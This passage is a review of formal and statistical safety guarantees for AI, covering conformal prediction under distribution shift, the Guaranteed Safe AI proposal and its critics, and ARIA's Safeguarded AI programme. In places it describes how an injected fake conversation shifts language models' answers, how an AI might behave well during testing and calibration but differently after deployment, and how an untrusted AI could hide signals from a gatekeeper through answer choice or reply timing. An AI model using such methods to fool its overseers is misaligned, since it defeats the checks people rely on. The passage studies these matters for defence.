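Distribution shift is the most serious objection, because it can invalidate the guarantee without visible signs. Bastani's group has developed several replies, each replacing the original assumption with another.

| Version | What may change | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each kind of input occurs | The right answer to a given input stays the same, and unlabelled inputs from the new setting are available |
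| Label shift | How often each answer occurs | Inputs with a given answer look the same as before, and unlabelled inputs from the new setting are available |
| Online adversarial | Anything, even in response to earlier predictions | The true answer arrives after each prediction, so that the method can adjust; coverage holds as an average over time |

For covariate shift, Bastani trains a second network to tell old inputs from new ones. If it can, the data have changed, though it may also miss a change. Bastani also uses its output to weight the calibration examples. If patients over 70 were 20% of the calibration data and are 40% of the patients at a new hospital, each patient over 70 in the calibration data counts double and each younger one counts three-quarters. The weights don't help if the new hospital sees a disease absent from the calibration data, or if the same scan now calls for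 a different diagnosis.

Hu and Su found a shift that this correction can't fix. They calibrated language models on multiple-choice questions, then showed them the same questions with a fabricated conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. Across four small open models, coverage fell from 90% to 74%. The conversation changed the score that the models gave the right answer, but the questions were the same, so every weight was exactly 1.

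The average again hid the largest drops in coverage. When Hu and Su combined the four models into one predictor, coverage on a band of low-confidence questions fell from 87% to 47%, while overall coverage was still 76%. An attacker can exploit this without knowing the right answers. Hu and Su targeted the 10% of questions on which the system was least confident and cut coverage there from 92% to 52%, while overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%.

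This matters most for systems that act alone when the set contains one answer and otherwise ask a person. Hu and Su found that the combined predictor acted on the attacker's answer in 12% of the questions where the conversation had turned a right answer into a wrong one. Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model in the study, did so in 71%.

These results don't contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover data from a different source. With a separate threshold for each model, Gemma-9B stayed at its 90% target while Qwen-7B fell to 61%, so these figures are a poor guide to how far a much stronger model would fall. But any text that an attacker can place in front of a model might shift its scores, including a fake conversation, a retrieved document, or the output of another component in the same program.

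Calibrating on questions with the fabricated conversation restored 90% coverage, but the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options, and the system acted alone on 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% before the attack. The defender would also have to anticipate the attack to collect this data. Bastani's adversarial version doesn't require that, which makes it the natural candidate for a defence, but Hu and Su left online methods to future work. Bastani's method also needs the true answer after each prediction, and people often consult a language model because they don't have the answer.

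## Guaranteed safe AI, its critics, and the points of disagreement

Bastani's guarantees cover systems with narrow tasks, such as a racing car or an image classifier. Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees for AI systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. The seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, prominent researchers who have warned that advanced AI could threaten human survival. The group thinks testing can't give enough confidence in such systems. ChatGPT went through months of testing before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

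They therefore want to require developers to show that any system above some threshold of risk or capability is safe, as makers of aircraft and medical devices already must. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposed making it illegal to build human-level AI without quantitative safety bounds, much as the law bars companies from selling drugs without them. The paper cites bridge building as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the rate to under 0.4%. But bridge engineers could draw on a fairly settled physics of loads and materials, and nobody has an equivalent for an AI system's effects on a society.

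### A model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks that the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model predicts. For a wheeled robot, the world model could be the equations of braking, the specification could be a rule against touching obstacles, and the verifier could be an SMT solver.

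Each part can be weak or strong, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options on three scales.

| Part | Near the bottom of the scale | At or near the top |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model with a proof that it follows from the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | Human judges go by their intuitions | A complete formal account of what people want in every context |
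| Verifier | Ad hoc testing | A proof short enough for a person to read and check |

Guaranteed safe AI doesn't require a verifier to rule out failure entirely. A sound upper limit on the probability of failure is enough, so both this proposal and Bastani's statistical work allow for some failures. But the proposal requires a world model, while a PAC guarantee has none and relies instead on future cases coming from the same distribution as the calibration data. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that assumption to fail over long periods, partly because powerful AI will itself change the conditions it works in. Bastani's verified decision tree for Pong, a game that poses no safety risk, easily meets their definition because the game's rules are a complete world model.

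Bastani's results bear on most of what the proposal's authors and critics disagree about.

### Can anyone write down the harm?

Andrew Dickson gives the example of misinformation in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context, so it isn't clear whether a definition of misinformation should include it. Even with a definition, a developer would have to model the minds of readers they know nothing about to prove that a chatbot never misinforms anyone.

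Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replied to this and other objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann accepts the objection for chatbots and doesn't consider the approach promising for them, but thinks it suits power grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well. There, engineers can specify which states a system must never enter, and they don't have to define harm in general.

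This is a large concession, because people use the most capable AI systems mainly through language. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who turned down an offer to co-author the proposal, complained in the discussion under Ammann's reply that its advocates talk about closed domains to argue that it is feasible, but about frontier AI to argue that it is important. The complaint is fair. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could add up to broad coverage, and that securing critical infrastructure would limit what a hostile AI could do. These measures would be valuable, but they would protect people from AI systems without making the systems themselves safe.

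Some of the dispute over specifications comes from misreading. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both criticise the idea of a DNA synthesis machine that proves each sequence harmless to humans. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says this is a thousand years of microbiology away. Steve Omohundro, who proposed such machines with Tegmark, says they meant something much simpler. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. An engineer can specify that today. But the board would still have to make the hard judgement about which sequences are harmful, and the machine couldn't make any useful new sequence until the board had approved it.

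A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* explains why a list like this is much easier to verify than a general ban on harm. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but it is far harder to prove that the program's ordinary-looking requests will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database, because the specification would have to describe every system the program might contact.

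Bastani has two ways to work without a definition. The first is to specify the behaviour of the whole machine, as with the robot that must not touch an obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the same approach for self-driving cars. The second is to use labelled examples in place of the definition. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow specifications that use neural networks to recognise human concepts, and Bastani's calibration would add a measured error rate to such specifications. But this requires people to supply the labels, which they can do in a second for a photograph of a chair but cannot do for whether a piece of advice will cause damage in five years.

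Young proves in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every such problem quickly. This more theoretical objection is weak in practice, because the basic logic problem inside every SMT solver is also NP-complete, and Z3 still settled the Pong question quickly.

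### Does the world model match the world?

Dickson mainly argues that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that the world isn't such a system. NASA engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could rule out certain bugs, but not a defective transistor or a bad landing. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software causes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so about 80% would remain even if the software were perfect.

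Biology is harder still. In 2022 researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, about the limit of what was possible. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, and predicting exactly how a new virus would affect a person could require simulating the whole body for years.

Ammann answers that a guarantee can rest on an inexact model, as long as the model includes everything that could really happen. It may also include many things that couldn't. For example, to show that a virus can't infect humans, researchers could compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, without simulating a body, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. The test would wrongly reject some gene therapies, and Ammann admits that the full scheme built on it is too hard for now.

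Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that such models can be both sound and precise enough to be useful. The miniature racing car that Bastani and colleagues verified is a small counterexample. Their verifier allowed for more states than the car could reach, but it still completed the proof. However, this took a great deal of computing, even for a track with no other cars. A model of city traffic would have to allow for everything that other drivers and pedestrians might do, and the set of possible states could soon include a crash whatever the car did.

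Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including doubts about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

After 1,000 steps, the bound falls to 37% if ε is one in a thousand, but is still 99.9% if ε is one in a million. The bound therefore depends heavily on ε, which can usually be estimated only by comparing the model's predictions with observations. That estimate again relies on the statistical assumption that future conditions will resemble past ones. VIPER's proofs have the same weakness, since they need known equations of motion.

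Ammann would also monitor the system while it runs. If observations stop matching the model, a simpler backup controller takes over. The verifier then has to show only that the backup can still bring the system to safety over the next few steps, which is much easier than proving safety for years. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This seems wrong, because the guarantee depends on the model being accurate, and the monitor checks whether it still is. A better objection is that many systems have no safe fallback like a robot's brakes. For example, an AI agent can't take back an email it has sent.

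Dickson also asks how anyone can know that a machine matches the one described in the proof, since it might contain a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. Ammann proposes cryptographic checks and tamper-resistant hardware. These could help with a chip in a data centre, but someone would still have to keep inspecting the hardware.

### Is a low error rate enough?

A low average error rate is a good target for a system whose failures are frequent but minor, and a poor one when a single failure could be catastrophic. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing help, and infer that it probably fails less than once per million miles. This inference is generous, because a car that fails at exactly that rate has a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure. An engineer would need about three million failure-free miles for 95% confidence.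 Even with a failure rate of one in a million, an AI service that handled ten million requests a day would fail ten times a day on average.

The same arithmetic applies to Bastani's methods, which also need examples. An engineer can collect 90 photographs with people in them, but nobody has 90 examples of an AI system causing a disaster, and millions of harmless requests may contain nothing that resembles one.

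An average failure rate also assumes that nobody deliberately chooses the inputs. If a safeguard misses 1% of dangerous requests, an attacker can search for one that gets through and then send it repeatedly. A proof that covers every input rules this out, at least within its model, but attackers can go outside the model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware.

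Adding safeguards helps less than it seems to. If two safeguards each miss 1% of attacks and fail independently, both miss only one attack in 10,000, a calculation Dalrymple and colleagues present as a standard engineering technique. But if an attack that fools one model tends to fool the other, both could miss as many as one in 100. Bastani's method of adding up failure rates doesn't require independence, so it is safer to use when someone is attacking the system.

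Dalrymple and colleagues worry that the AI itself could be the attacker, recognising when it is under test and behaving well until deployment. Such a system would also behave well during calibration, so the resulting error rate could not be relied on after deployment. Bastani addresses the different problem of unreliable networks, and none of his guarantees covers a model that deliberately behaves differently during calibration.

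Ammann's defence is to limit how much an untrusted AI can communicate. If the verifier accepts an answer only with a proof that it is the only correct one, the AI can either give that answer or decline, so it controls a single bit of information and has almost no room for a hidden message. This would work for factoring a number. But most useful tasks have many acceptable answers, and an AI that can choose among 1,024 acceptable programs controls ten bits each time. One commenter pointed out that the AI could also signal through how long it takes to reply.

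### Do the methods keep up with larger models?

Hatfield-Dodds says that model weights, the billions of numbers inside a large network, are "completely intractable to reason about". Ammann largely agrees, but says the proposal doesn't depend on reasoning about them. A "gatekeeper" would stand between the AI and the world, and the AI would have to supply a proof with each answer. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is hard, so the gatekeeper could be simple however large and opaque the AI was.

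Tegmark's talk describes another route, similar to VIPER. A tool extracted the algorithm from a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote it as Python code. The team then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. As with VIPER, the proof covers the simpler copy, not the network itself. Tegmark calls it a toy example, and addition is much easier to specify than the tasks people use frontier models for.

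Bastani's own record is mixed. His verified policies are far smaller than a modern language model, while his statistical methods work on a network of any size. Eureka, a 2023 system he co-authored and the best known of his projects with code-writing models, offers no guarantees. It gives GPT-4 the code of a simulated environment and asks for several reward functions. It then trains a robot with each one, reports the results to GPT-4 and asks for better ones. The final reward functions beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

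Performance is a sensible test in a simulator, where a robot can fall over thousands of times without harm. But a reward function is also a kind of specification, since it defines the robot's goal. Eureka therefore has an AI write the specification, which is the part that Ammann most wants people to check.

Gagandeep Singh of the University of Illinois argues that formal methods can handle the largest models. In his June keynote, *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, Singh (2026) described frameworks that certify properties such as whether a model writes secure code and how likely it is to produce catastrophic answers in conversation. He says these generalise better than benchmarks or red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. He also described agents that provably obey constraints on privacy and misalignment.

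The certificates cover specified properties, and none of them proves that a model is safe. Lummis (2026), in *GSAI Seminar May 2026*, lists three papers behind the work, and the title of one, *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, suggests that it measures risk rather than proving there is none. A certificate of that kind would be closer to Bastani's statistical guarantees than to the Pong proof, and its usefulness would depend on which conversations it covers. Singh does show that formal guarantees are possible for frontier models, as long as the guaranteed claim is narrow.

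The most impressive recent result concerns ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). By comparison, verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years.

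The libraries came from a Google project that feeds software random inputs to make it crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that for 239 of the project's test programs, any input under 64 megabytes leads to a normal exit, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The proofs assume a model of the processor and operating system, and they don't show that the libraries do what they are meant to do.

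These proofs are about code that an AI examined or repaired. A separate program checks them, so they would be just as valid if Claude were untrustworthy, and they are no evidence that Claude is trustworthy. A model that writes valid proofs could still help a criminal. Hatfield-Dodds made this point before the Anthropic project, welcoming AI-written verified software but denying that it could replace work on AI safety.

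The project also tests Dickson's prediction that AI won't make the proposal workable in time. Dickson expected AI to get better at proving theorems, which it has done on a huge scale, but doubted that it would soon help much with models and specifications. That question is still open, because crash-freedom was an easy property to choose and the test programs already existed. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a company that sells verification, agree that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck as proofs have become easier to produce.

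The proposal's main public funder, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has moved in the same direction. It set up a programme under Dalrymple, initially to show that AI could work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had cancelled a plan to develop specialised AI for the work because ordinary frontier models would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. Dalrymple then became an adviser to the programme, and Ammann took over as director. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The £18 million meant for specialised AI now goes to tools for modelling and proof,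 and the first applications are in cybersecurity.

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme is spending £22 million of its £59 million on eight projects to produce proofs for real software and hardware. One aim is to contain AI agents, where a proof about code could make the AI itself less dangerous. An agent inside a verified container can't break out through a software bug that the proof rules out, whatever the agent intends, but it can still do harm through any access that people give it.
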